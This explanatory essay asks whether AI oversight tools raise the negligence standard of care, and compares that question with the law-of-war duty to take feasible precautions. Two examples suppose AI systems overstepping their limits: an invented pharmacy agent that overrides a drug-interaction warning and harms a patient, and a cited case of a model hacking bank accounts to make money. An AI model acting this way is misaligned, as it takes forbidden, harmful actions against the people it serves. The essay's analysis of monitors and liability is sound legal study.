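# Whether better oversight tools raise the standard of care for AI developers and deployers

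## The question and the legal ideas it needs

The standard of care is how careful the law requires a person or firm to be. Anyone who falls below it commits a breach and may have to pay for the resulting harm. Because carefulness depends partly on the equipment people have, lawyers have long argued about whether the law starts to require the use of a new tool that could prevent harm. Courts have faced this question in civil liability cases about ship radios, medical tests and product designs, and military lawyers have faced it with precision weapons and surveillance. The same question now applies to oversight tools for artificial intelligence (AI), which are methods for finding out what an AI system can do, is doing or is disposed to do.

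Suppose a pharmacy chain processes repeat prescriptions with an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks by itself as well as answer questions. The software includes an optional monitor, a second AI model that reads each order before it goes out and holds suspicious ones for a pharmacist. The monitor costs a little per order, slows the queue and sometimes stops harmless orders, so the chain leaves it off. The agent then overrides a warning that two drugs interact dangerously, and a patient takes both and ends up in hospital. In later tests, the monitor catches about nine in ten orders of this kind.

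Does the monitor's existence make the chain's omission a breach? The patient's lawyer would point out that the monitor was already installed, was cheap, and was built by the vendor to catch this sort of mistake. The chain's lawyer might answer that no other pharmacy used it, that pharmacists already checked a sample of orders, and that false alarms delay medicines people need. Both sets of facts seem relevant, and it isn't obvious how to weigh them.

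The case is invented, but the literature contains similar ones. One is in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). Tort law covers civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue. In the article's example, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. According to the article, the developer is plausibly liable under existing American law for failing to take reasonable precautions, but there is little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models, so nobody can be sure how courts will define those precautions.

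### Three duties

In the pharmacy case the firm already had the tool. Change that fact and the legal question changes too, because "the firm should have used a monitor" can mean three different things:

- A duty to use is a duty to use a tool one already has. A driver whose car has working headlights has to switch them on after dark.
- A duty to acquire is a duty to obtain a tool that exists. A landlord lets a flat with a gas boiler, and the hardware shop down the road sells carbon monoxide alarms. The question is whether the landlord has to buy one.
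- A duty to develop is a duty to create a tool that does not yet exist. A pram maker learns that its folding hinge traps children's fingers, and nobody makes a guard that fits. The question is whether the maker has to design one.

If the pharmacy's software had no monitor but another company sold one, the patient would have to show a duty to acquire it. If nobody had yet built a monitor that could read prescription orders, the patient would have to show a duty to develop one. The evidence gets weaker with each step, because an expert can test an installed monitor on the order that hurt the patient but can only guess how well one that didn't exist would have worked.

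The boundaries between using, acquiring and developing a tool can blur, particularly with software. Researchers may publish a method with all its code, but a firm may still need months of engineering to make it work on its own model. It's not clear whether that firm would be acquiring a tool or developing one. A monitor that ships with a product but needs a paid licence is also hard to classify as either use or acquisition.

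### The tools and the firms

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour, usually before release. For example, testers might check whether a model can break into a simulated company network. Van der Merwe and colleagues count evaluations for dangerous capabilities and safeguards against misuse among the precautions that leading AI companies can take.

Interpretability covers methods that examine a model's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes a model as a complex mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. The model computes a great many intermediate numbers along the way. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that accompany something they care about, such as the model treating a situation as a test.

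Monitoring is automated or human review of what a system does while it runs. The pharmacy's monitor can hold an order before it leaves the building. A different monitor might only write a log for someone to read the next morning, which would be too late to help the first patient but might protect the second.

A blocking monitor can stop a harmful act directly, but an evaluation or an interpretability study prevents harm only if someone acts on the findings by delaying a release, retraining the model or restricting its use. A claim that a firm should have run an evaluation is therefore partly a claim about what the firm would have done with the result.

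A developer trains a model, and a deployer puts it to use. One firm can be both, such as a company that runs a public chatbot on a model it trained. The pharmacy chain is only a deployer. Often more than two parties are involved. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* lists data providers, foundation model developers, application developers and users. A foundation model is a versatile model, trained on very large amounts of data, that other firms can build products on. In the pharmacy case, one company may have trained the model and another turned it into a prescription agent. The chain sees every prescription, but it probably cannot look inside the model. The company that trained the model can do that, though it may never see a prescription.

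### Negligence

Negligence is the branch of tort law that deals with carelessness. An injured person has to establish four elements. The first is duty, which means that the defendant owed this person reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that in American law everyone owes that duty by default to the people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. The second is breach, which means that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care. The third is causation, which links the breach to the injury, and the fourth is damage, a loss that the law recognises. The hospital stay is plainly damage, and few people would doubt that a pharmacy owes its patients care. The pharmacy chain and the patient mainly dispute breach and, to a lesser degree, causation.

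Five questions help organise the argument about breach: whether the tool works, whether the firm can get it, how much harm it prevents beyond the measures already in place, what it costs, and whether it adds new risks. Some American judges weigh some of these factors using the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Courts also consult precedent and expert opinion, and they treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

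Causation usually starts with the "but for" test: would the injury have happened but for the breach? Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so a monitor that catches nine in ten such orders makes the patient's case fairly easy, and one that catches three in ten would make it hard. The test is not always the last word. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* describes two ways in which an English court might relax it. The court may ask whether the defendant materially contributed to the damage, or it may apply the Fairchild exception, which lets some claimants succeed by proving that the defendant materially increased the risk. (The exception takes its name from a case about workers who could not prove which employer's asbestos had made them ill.)

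The monitor's quality matters to both causation and breach. A court can use everything experts have learned since the accident to decide causation, but it must judge breach by what a careful firm would have known beforehand. Tests run only after the patient fell ill help prove that the monitor would have worked, but they don't show that the chain was careless to leave it off.

Much of the recent English thinking on this comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The Taskforce is a LawTech UK initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). On 7 July 2026 it published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England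 and Wales*. The statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. It is neither legislation nor a judgment, so courts are free to disagree with it.

The Taskforce expects contracts to allocate most AI losses and negligence to provide the main framework where they don't, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. It also expects the standard of care to depend heavily on the facts at each point in the supply chain. The law firm Freshfields reports the Taskforce's view that courts can often apply the ordinary rules of negligence to AI without much difficulty. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the Taskforce also found that professionals may be liable for failing to use AI when a competent member of their profession would have used it. This finding bears directly on the three duties. It plainly covers an accountant who ignores software already on the office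 computer. It could also cover one whose firm never bought the software, in which case professionals would in effect have a duty to acquire AI.

American law has no equivalent statement yet. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practitioners whose summaries of the common law carry weight in court, announced a project called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* to work out principles for AI cases. Scholars still disagree about whether negligence is the right starting point. Most have preferred other forms of liability, but Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, arguing that foundation models do so many different things that they need a general and flexible body of law.

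### Standards, fixed rules and strict liability

A fixed rule sets out exactly what is required, while what a standard of care requires depends on the circumstances. Under a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, driving at 31 breaks the rule even on an empty road. Under a standard such as "drive with reasonable care", 25 may be too fast in thick fog. If a regulation required every AI agent handling prescriptions to run under a monitor, the pharmacy chain would have broken it, and the parties could argue only about what counts as a monitor. American courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, so a fixed rule can also settle what a standard requires.

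Rules and standards both have drawbacks. A regulator writing a rule has to foresee the problem and keep the rule up to date. Under a standard, a court can take account of a tool that lawmakers did not anticipate, but it does so slowly and after somebody has been harmed. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before a judge decides them. A firm deciding today whether to switch on a monitor may therefore get no answer from the courts for a long time.

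Under strict liability, defendants pay for harm they cause even if they took every possible care. American courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas, and are reluctant to add others. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which discusses the Taskforce's draft statement, says that in England losses usually "lie where they fall", meaning the victim bears them, unless someone was negligent or had promised a result. The main exception is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products and can apply when a tangible product contains an AI system.

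If the pharmacy chain were strictly liable, the patient would not need to mention the monitor. The chain would still have a financial reason to switch it on, since fewer poisonings mean fewer payouts, but no court would have to decide whether leaving it off was careless. Whether a new tool raises the standard of care is therefore mostly a question about negligence, but it also arises in product liability, which is often not fully strict. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe American product liability as a mixture in which some of the tests resemble negligence.

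### The law of war

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a conflict may fight. The United Nations Charter governs whether a state may go to war at all. Once fighting starts, humanitarian law applies equally to every side, whoever began it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with these rules, explains this in *What is international humanitarian law?*.

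The core treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined. They mainly protect people who are out of the fighting, such as the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians under occupation. Additional Protocol I of 8 June 1977 supplements them for international conflicts, chiefly wars between states, and contains detailed rules on how to carry out an attack. It had 175 parties by June 2025. The military powers that have not joined include the United States, Iran and Pakistan, which signed but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Turkey, which have not signed.

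Its main rules still apply to those states through customary law, which grows out of general practice that states accept as law and in principle binds them all. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) count the duty to take precautions as customary law in *Precautions in Attack*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of the subject.

Three principles govern attacks. Distinction requires the parties to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, and Article 57 of the Protocol lists steps the attacker must take, several of which require doing whatever is "feasible".

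*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) recounts an example from the 1991 Gulf War that helps show how the principles fit together. Coalition pilots had to destroy bridges in Iraqi cities. If a bridge was a military objective and the expected civilian harm was not excessive, attacking it would satisfy distinction and proportionality, but the pilots would still have to take precautions. They were advised to fly along the length of the bridge, so that a bomb released too early or too late would, with luck, fall in the river instead of on houses.

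The law of war also contains both fixed rules and standards. The ICRC's *Principles and rules of international humanitarian law* (2020) treats distinction and the ban on disproportionate attacks as absolute, so a commander cannot plead that compliance was not feasible. The duty to take precautions does depend on feasibility, and in that respect it resembles negligence. The division is not entirely clean, because a commander still needs judgment to decide what is "excessive".

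### Why compare the two

A military attacker choosing precautions and a firm guarding against accidents face a similar question about what a careful actor would do with the means available, and neither has to guarantee success. Quéguiner writes that the duty to verify a target does not impose an obligation of result, and cites the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, who considers it a duty of due diligence and good faith. Quéguiner also accepts that what the law expects of a party depends partly on its economic and technological development, and he cites an observation that environmental law works in a similar way. This bears on whether a village pharmacy has to take the same precautions as a national chain.

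The comparison is also useful in practice because military lawyers already distinguish the duty to use a technology from the duty to acquire it, while people discussing AI oversight often treat the two as the same. Since at least the early 1990s, they have argued about whether an army that owns precision-guided bombs has to use them, and they treat whether it has to buy them as a separate question.

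The two bodies of law also differ in ways that limit how much one can borrow from the other. The law of war permits deliberate violence and weighs civilian harm against military advantage, while a pharmacy has no such permission. An attacker can violate the law of war without hurting any civilians. In Quéguiner's view, for example, bombing a target on mere suspicion that it is military is a violation. A negligence claim, by contrast, requires an injury. A state that violates the Protocol incurs international responsibility, while a negligent firm pays damages to the person it injured.

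## What "feasible" means in the law of war

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions that an attacker owes to civilians. The word "feasible" appears in only two of its clauses, one about checking the target and one about choosing weapons and tactics. Better sensors and more accurate bombs affect these two clauses most directly, so the meaning of "feasible" matters a good deal. The other clauses use different wording, and some are stricter.

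### Article 57, clause by clause

Under Article 57(1), armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in their military operations. That term is wider than "attacks" and includes troop movements before any fighting, which is why Quéguiner thinks the clause creates a duty of its own and is more than a preamble. On this view, a tank column that drove through a crowded market when there was an empty road beside it could break the rule without firing a shot. But the duty is a loose one. Neuman (2017), in *Considering the Principle of Precautions*, reads it as an obligation to stay alert to the effects on civilians and to reduce them where feasible. It doesn't, by itself, put civilians ahead of reasonable military requirements. (Neuman used to head the Israeli military's international law department, but was speaking in a personal capacity.)

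Article 57(2) requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Quéguiner writes that if they are in doubt, they must get more information before they attack. They must also find out what surrounds the target, because otherwise they can't estimate the civilian harm. Switzerland made a reservation limiting the duties in Article 57(2) to commanding officers of battalions and larger units. Neuman sees no reason to read such a limit into the text, and argues that the duties fall on anyone with the authority and practical ability to carry them out. That can include soldiers on the ground.

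When the same people choose the means and methods of an attack, they must take "all feasible precautions" to prevent incidental harm to civilians, or at least to minimise it. Means are weapons and methods are tactics. Many of Quéguiner's examples concern tactics. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in German-occupied countries at times when the workers were away. In 1991, the coalition against Iraq decided against landing at Kuwait City from the sea, partly because fighting in the streets would have badly harmed civilians. Neuman mentions finer choices, such as a delayed fuse, which makes a bomb explode a few milliseconds after impact and so scatter fewer fragments. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause ever requires attackers to use precise weapons.

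The next two clauses don't mention feasibility. Planners must refrain from an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm. Forces must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, that the target isn't military, or that it has special protection, as a hospital does. Quéguiner stresses that the duty to cancel or suspend binds crews as well as planners. He recounts an example from a NATO briefing in April 1999, in which a pilot had already launched a weapon at a radar site when he noticed a church nearby. The pilot steered the weapon away and let it explode in the woods.

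Attackers also have to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". *Feasible precautions during urban attacks* (Griffiths, 2021) gives the example of an air-defence installation. The attacker owes no warning if the installation is in a remote place, where the attack won't affect civilians, but must give one if it is in a city, unless circumstances rule it out. A warning can also come too early to be effective. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities on 12 April 1999 about an attack on the radio and television tower in Belgrade, but didn't attack until eleven days later. By then, according to Quéguiner, nobody found the threat plausible.

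Under Article 57(3), an attacker choosing between targets that would give a similar military advantage must pick the one that endangers civilians least. If an army could cut the enemy's telephone network either at an exchange in town or on lines far from any houses, it would have to choose the lines.

### Different wording for ships, aircraft and defenders

For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" instead of feasible ones. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how the law of war applies to cyber operations, treats this as a different standard and applies it only to operations against targets that are not on land, so an air raid on a city still falls under "feasible". It's hard to say how much the difference in wording matters. "Reasonable" seems to allow skipping a possible step that would achieve little, while "feasible", read literally,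 does not. But if "feasible" already involves weighing military and humanitarian considerations, as several states have declared, most of that difference disappears.

Article 58 requires the side under attack, "to the maximum extent feasible", to try to remove civilians from the vicinity of military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions, such as building shelters. Some states at the 1974–1977 diplomatic conference that drew up the Protocol doubted that they could comply. Switzerland objected most strongly, because its people live mainly in the valleys, where any fighting would also take place. Italy's delegation read "to the maximum extent feasible" as a limit on the duties, which applied only if and as far as circumstances allowed.

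*Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017) argues for a more demanding reading of "feasible". It contends that the present understanding protects civilians less and less well as cities grow, while advanced technology makes it easier for defenders to separate or shelter them, so the meaning of the term will have to expand. This is very close to saying that a new tool raises the standard of care, but it is a proposal for how the law should change and doesn't show that states have accepted it.

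### Competing definitions

The Protocol never defines "feasible". According to Griffiths, the delegates could not agree on a definition, and the negotiating record indicates only that the word generally means balancing humanitarian considerations against those relevant to military success. The lack of a definition also affects states outside the treaty, because the customary rule, as Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck formulate it, requires "all feasible precautions" too. States have tried to define the term through declarations.

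When the United Kingdom signed the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" meant whatever was practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of military operations. Canada and West Germany told the conference much the same. Quéguiner reports the worry that this definition would let belligerents put their military interests first. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it replaced the reference to success with "humanitarian and military considerations".

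Belgium and Canada made similar declarations on ratification. The same definition appears in Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, and amended Protocol II, on mines and booby-traps, of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Griffiths adds that, in the case of Stanislav Galić, the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia recognised the definition as the established position of states.

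Article 3(10) of the amended Protocol II goes on to list some of the circumstances that count when an army lays mines:

- the short-term and long-term effect on local civilians for as long as the minefield exists
- possible measures to protect them, such as fences, signs, warnings and monitoring
- the availability and feasibility of alternatives
- the short-term and long-term military need for the minefield

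Because the definition mentions alternatives, what counts as feasible depends partly on whether there is another way to do the job. An army that could block a road with a barrier and a few guards has to consider doing so before it mines the road. Article 57 contains no such list, but it's hard to see how anyone could judge a choice of weapons without asking what else was available.

The French text of Article 57, which has the same authority as the English, uses the phrase "tout ce qui est pratiquement possible", or everything that is practically possible. In *Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, Schmitt (2005), a professor of international law, argues that this wording supports a common-sense reading under which an attacker doesn't have to use every sensor it owns before every attack. Taken alone, the phrase could instead mean that an attacker must do whatever it physically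 can, with no balancing.

In its official 1987 commentary, the ICRC also appealed to common sense and good faith, but it refused to count military success in itself as a factor in feasibility. It thought the factor "too broad" and feared that attackers who invoked success might neglect their humanitarian obligations. Schmitt, who quotes the passage, notes that it concerns checking targets.

One of Neuman's cases helps show how these readings differ. The Israeli air force once attacked a single floor of a house where the leaders of an armed group were meeting, to limit the harm to civilians. The strike failed because the leaders were on another floor. Neuman argues that if a commander reasonably expected that destroying the whole building would be much more likely to succeed, the duty to take precautions would not confine the attack to one floor, as long as the attack satisfied the other rules.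 This conclusion depends on counting the mission's success when deciding what is feasible. Otherwise, the commander would have trouble explaining why the smaller strike, which was plainly possible, was not required.

The later British wording doesn't settle the point, because "military considerations" can easily include the chance of success. But it clearly requires the commander to weigh the risk to civilians against that chance.

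There is more agreement about capability. India's delegation told the conference that the rules don't require a party to do what is beyond its means. Griffiths concludes that a modern army's use of drones to check targets sets no binding precedent for an army without comparable resources. What is feasible therefore depends first on the equipment a force already has, so it is much easier to read Article 57 as requiring a force to use that equipment than as requiring it to acquire more.

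### Judging without hindsight

Because the duty concerns conduct, not results, civilian deaths don't by themselves prove a violation. A guidance system can fail, and a careful search can produce a wrong answer. Quéguiner quotes the lawyer William Fenrick, who describes a duty to take practicable measures in good faith and accepts that people who do so may make mistakes. The attacker's state is responsible for a mistake if the attacker was negligent, but not if it took all feasible precautions.

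The British declaration also says that commanders have to decide on the basis of the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time", which excludes hindsight. Suppose a crew bombs a warehouse that every source describes as an ammunition store, and journalists later discover that several families had moved in the night before. The discovery doesn't show that the crew broke the law. That depends on whether a feasible check would have revealed the families beforehand.

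It's less clear how to treat information that the attacker could have had but did not seek. West Germany's statement at the conference referred only to information "available" to commanders, which could mean only what they already had. "Reasonably available" can also include a report that nobody asked for. Quéguiner takes the fairly strict view that attackers must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them.

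He applies this to an incident on 14 April 1999. NATO had already attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times when its planners began to doubt that the vehicles were military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large groups. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower, more stable aircraft to check. When they learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles, they called off further attacks. Quéguiner approves of the pause, but adds that the planners might still be liable because their doubts should have surfaced before the first wave. The planners could presumably see the size of the convoy from the start, so this criticism doesn't rely on hindsight.

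A committee that reviewed the NATO campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor thought that a small number of failures doesn't necessarily make precautions inadequate if they have worked in a very high percentage of cases. Quéguiner partly agrees, but he thinks that each incident still needs its own review and that repeated failures must lead the attacker to change its precautions. After several failures, a commander would struggle to claim ignorance of the weakness.

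### What goes into the judgment

Schmitt and Neuman both list things that a commander should consider, and the two lists overlap heavily. Put together, they come to roughly this:

- How much doubt is there about the target, and how far would another check clear it up? Neuman asks for reasonable certainty, never absolute certainty.
- How old is the information? A bunker that took years to build is probably still a bunker months later, but a report that a senior fighter was in a certain house several days ago has lost much of its value.
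- How long would the precaution take, and would the chance to attack pass in the meantime?
- How many civilians would the attack endanger, especially if the identification is wrong?
- What else needs the same equipment? A drone that is confirming one target can't protect troops or look for other targets, and a commander may want to save scarce weapons for later in the war.
- How much danger would the precaution create for the attacker's own forces?

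The ICRC also mentions the importance and urgency of destroying the target. Neither Schmitt nor Neuman lists money as a factor. None of these sources gives the factors fixed weights, and the usual test is what a reasonable commander would have done in the same circumstances. Griffiths points out that this test rules out some easy excuses. If a dust storm grounds the drones, the commander still has to consider other ways of checking, such as sending soldiers to look.

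Suppose a commander has a reliable report, an hour old, that an enemy general is in a farmhouse with no civilians nearby. A drone could be overhead in twenty minutes to confirm it, nobody else needs the drone, and the general plans to stay the night. Waiting has almost no downside, so the check is feasible and the commander has to make it. If everything else were the same but a car was due to collect the general in ten minutes, the drone would arrive too late. On Neuman's account, the commander could then reasonably attack without it.

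But the deadline doesn't lower the certainty that the law requires. The report must still give reasonable grounds for believing that the general is in the farmhouse. If the report rested on a rumour, the commander would have to let the car leave.

### How much risk soldiers must accept

Lawyers argue most about the danger to the attacker's own forces. NATO's 1999 campaign in Yugoslavia made the issue prominent because its aircraft often flew high, where they were safer from air defences. After NATO accidentally attacked a column of Albanian refugees, some critics said the pilots could have avoided it by flying low enough to see whom they were bombing. Human Rights Watch concluded that altitude seemed to have prevented a pilot from identifying the target properly, and that NATO's precautions were inadequate. Flying lower was physically possible, so the argument is about whether it was feasible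 in the legal sense.

Schmitt writes that no express rule requires members of the armed forces to put themselves at risk to spare civilians, but that they may not choose their tactics without regard to the effect on civilians. Since feasibility involves balancing soldiers' safety against harm to civilians, Schmitt thinks it reasonable to expect soldiers to accept some risk, and more of it as the expected civilian harm increases.

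Schmitt also cautions that bombing from higher up is not always worse. Unguided bombs become less accurate with height, but guided bombs often become more accurate because they have longer to home in on the target. A pilot with guided bombs who flew lower might therefore identify the target better but hit it less reliably.

A. P. V. Rogers, a British military lawyer whom Schmitt quotes with approval, writes that soldiers and civilians alike should suffer as few casualties as the pressures of the fighting permit, though the law does not demand a war without casualties. Unlike Schmitt, he offers no sliding scale in this passage, so it gives little help to a commander who can protect civilians only by endangering a pilot. He also bases the demand on law, political expediency and public sentiment combined, so it is unclear how much of it the law requires.

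Neuman gives more weight to protecting troops. If a commander could achieve the same aim by bombing a target or by sending in soldiers, but the soldiers would face a much higher risk, the commander might reasonably conclude that sending them was not feasible. Neuman cites the review of the NATO campaign, which advised against indictments. But Schmitt notes that the review applied a standard of recklessness. A pilot or planner can omit a feasible precaution without being reckless, so the review supports Neuman's view less than it first appears to.

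Quéguiner leans the other way, at least where the enemy uses civilians as human shields. He accepts that their presence requires greater precaution and makes the attacker's task considerably harder, but considers this tolerable because it is one of the many risks troops accept in war.

Schmitt's sliding scale seems to fit the definition of "feasible" best, since the definition mentions humanitarian and military considerations together and gives neither automatic priority. The scale would rule out both a policy of accepting no risk to pilots, however many civilians were in danger, and a blanket requirement to fly low enough to see every target. It provides no figures for the cases in between, so two conscientious commanders could apply it to the same raid and send their pilots in at different heights.

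## Whether an army must use or buy more precise weapons

Suppose an air force has two kinds of bomb that would each destroy a bridge, and one is much less likely to hit the houses nearby. Article 57 requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons, which seems to mean that the air force must use the more accurate bomb. Lawyers disagree about this, although some of their disagreement is about wording. They have mostly rejected the idea that Article 57 also requires an air force with only the less accurate kind to buy the other.

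### A cheap guidance kit

The usual measure of a bomb's accuracy is its circular error probable, the radius of a circle within which half the bombs will fall. For an American B-17 bomber in the Second World War, it was about 3,300 feet. Planners needed roughly 9,000 bombs from 1,500 sorties to have a high probability of destroying one small target. Markham and Schmitt (2013), in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*, date the major change in accuracy to the Vietnam War, when laser guidance allowed a single aircraft to destroy a target in one attack.

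The Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, made guidance cheap. It is a tail kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one, steering by satellite and by inertial navigation, which tracks the bomb's own movements. In 2005, Schmitt put the price at roughly $20,000 and the circular error probable at about 20 feet when dropped from as far as 15 miles away. Laser-guided bombs could be more accurate, but JDAMs were more plentiful and most aircraft could carry them after a simple modification. American forces dropped 6,529 of them in the 2003 Iraq campaign, which at Schmitt's price comes to about $130 million.

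Civilians benefit from a JDAM because the attacker misses by less, can often use a smaller charge and has less need to come back for a second attempt. It doesn't make a given bomb's explosion any smaller, though, and half of the bombs still land outside the 20-foot circle. Schmitt also points out that accurate weapons let commanders attack city targets they would previously have left alone because the civilian harm would have been excessive. Each raid may do less damage while the number of raids near people's homes goes up.

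### No duty, or a duty in cities

Danielle Infeld, writing in 1992 after the Gulf War, argued that the law of war defines which targets an army may attack and doesn't regulate which weapon it uses against them. In a passage that Quéguiner quotes, she denies that any legal concept requires the most discriminating weapon. The attacker only has to balance military necessity against unnecessary suffering, so as to respect proportionality. (Markham and Schmitt list Infeld among those who claim a duty to use guided weapons. Schmitt's own 2005 article cites her as an opponent of the idea, which fits the passage much better.)

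The Australian military manual of 1994 similarly held that having guided weapons in the inventory did not oblige Australian forces to prefer them, even if conventional weapons might cause collateral damage. It treated the choice as a command decision, guided by military necessity, unnecessary suffering and proportionality.

Proportionality sets only an upper limit on civilian harm. Suppose planners expect an unguided raid on an ammunition dump to kill four civilians and a guided raid to kill one. The dump is important enough that four deaths would not be excessive. If proportionality were the only test, the commander could choose the unguided bombs without giving any reason. Quéguiner objects that Article 57 has a separate clause on the choice of weapons, which requires attackers to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. This seems right, because if the clause allowed any harm short of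 excessive, it would add nothing to the proportionality rule.

Stuart Belt went much further than Quéguiner, arguing in the *Naval Law Review* in 2000 that a customary rule requiring precision munitions in urban areas had already emerged. Schmitt rejects this and adds that Belt tied the duty to proportionality, when any such duty would have to come from the clause on choosing weapons. A supporter of Belt could simply move the duty to that clause. The evidence is a bigger problem for Belt's argument, since a practice becomes a customary rule only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it.

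The use of precision munitions grew between 1991 and 2003. According to Schmitt, they featured in 8.8% of attacks in the American-led air campaign of 1991. In NATO's 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia, they made up about a third of the munitions that aircraft dropped. The share was 65% in Afghanistan in 2001 and 68% in Iraq in 2003.

The 1991 figure depends on what one counts. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Paul Kaminski, then the Pentagon's top weapons official, as saying that only 2% of all weapons expended in that air war were precision-guided. Kaminski also said that guided weapons made up over 90% of the ordnance that American forces used in Bosnia in 1995. If so, the share in the much larger 1999 campaign was far below the share in Bosnia. That drop is hard to reconcile with a legal rule that had been steadily taking hold, and easier to explain by the size of the campaigns and the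 stocks available. But none of these percentages is limited to cities, where Belt said the duty applied.

There is even less evidence that states thought the law required this. *Legal and Ethical Lessons of NATO's Kosovo Campaign* (Wall, 2002) records a 2001 discussion among military lawyers and scholars at the United States Naval War College. W. Hays Parks, an American expert on the law of war, said people might disagree about whether there was an obligation to use guided munitions in every case, but he thought they would all agree that American forces would not give the weapons up, because they wanted to hold civilian casualties down. Wanting to limit civilian casualties is a good reason to use guided bombs, but it doesn't show a belief that the law requires them.

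Lucas (2003), in *Precision Guided Munitions and Collateral Damage*, asked whether the Martens Clause could help form a customary rule requiring guided weapons. Under this old treaty provision, principles drawn from custom, humanity and public conscience protect people whom no specific rule covers. Lucas, a US Air Force major, thought such a rule unlikely because new weapons keep appearing, custom forms slowly, and international law favors general principles over specific prohibitions where no treaty governs the matter. The first two reasons reinforce each other, because a rule about one generation of bombs could be obsolete before states had settled on it. Lucas still concluded that the law might require a guided weapon in a particular case.

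### Using what one has

Schmitt agrees with Infeld that states with precision weapons need not always use them. He thinks this holds even when the weapons are immediately available and would reduce civilian harm. But he also holds that what is feasible depends on the attacker's technology, so forces with precise weapons must take more care than forces without them. Quéguiner acknowledges that most legal writers leave the choice of weapon to the belligerent, but his own view seems stricter. He holds that the law requires a state to use such weapons as soon as it has them and can practically use them.

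Schmitt and Quéguiner disagree less than they seem to. Schmitt also writes that once a state has bought equipment and supplied it to its forces in the field, they must use it if it is available, makes good military sense and will minimise the effect on civilians. Quéguiner's phrase "practically possible" also makes the duty conditional. In the case of the ammunition dump, both would expect the commander to choose the guided bomb unless there was a good military reason not to.

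Schmitt and Quéguiner might disagree about equipment in storage. Suppose a government has 5,000 JDAM kits in a depot at home while its squadrons abroad fly with unguided bombs. For Schmitt, the duty begins when the kits reach the forces in the field, and Markham and Schmitt deny that states have to field precision weapons at all. For Quéguiner, it begins when the kits enter the arsenal. If a transport aircraft could deliver them two days before a planned raid, his wording suggests that the government should send them. An advantage of his version is that a government couldn't escape the duty by leaving the kits in storage. An objection is that the relevant clause binds the people who plan or decide on an attack, and they may have no control over the depot.

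Experts convened by HPCR, a Harvard programme, adopted the rules in the *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009) by consensus. Under Rule 8, there is no specific obligation to use precision-guided weapons, but in some situations an attacker may be unable to avoid an indiscriminate attack, or to minimise collateral damage, without them.

The two halves of Rule 8 are compatible. No rule singles out guided weapons, but the general rules can leave a commander with only one lawful weapon. If only a laser-guided bomb can hit a missile launcher without hitting the clinic next door, and the squadron has one to spare, the commander must use it or leave the launcher alone. The manual isn't binding, but Markham and Schmitt regard it as authoritative and reach much the same result themselves. They accept that the law may require precision weapons when using them is feasible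 and would reduce harm to civilians.

### Buying what one lacks

Hardly anyone disputes that armies have no legal duty to acquire more precise weapons. Markham and Schmitt describe the battlefield as "come as you are". Quéguiner finds no duty to acquire the most precise weapons on the market, even for a state that can afford them. Schmitt allows that a state may have a moral obligation to buy such weapons within its means, but treats the decision as national policy, even where affordable technology would save many civilians.

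Lawyers who care about minimising harm stop short of a duty to buy precise weapons partly because of the treaty's wording and partly for political reasons. The clause on choosing weapons applies to people who plan or decide on attacks, and the people who write defence budgets usually do neither. Quéguiner reports that Schmitt once considered basing a duty to own guided weapons on a percentage of national product or defence spending, but doubted that states would readily accept a limit on their freedom to set their own budgets. A percentage would also be a crude measure, because a small country with no plans to bomb other countries might protect more civilians by spending the money on shelters.

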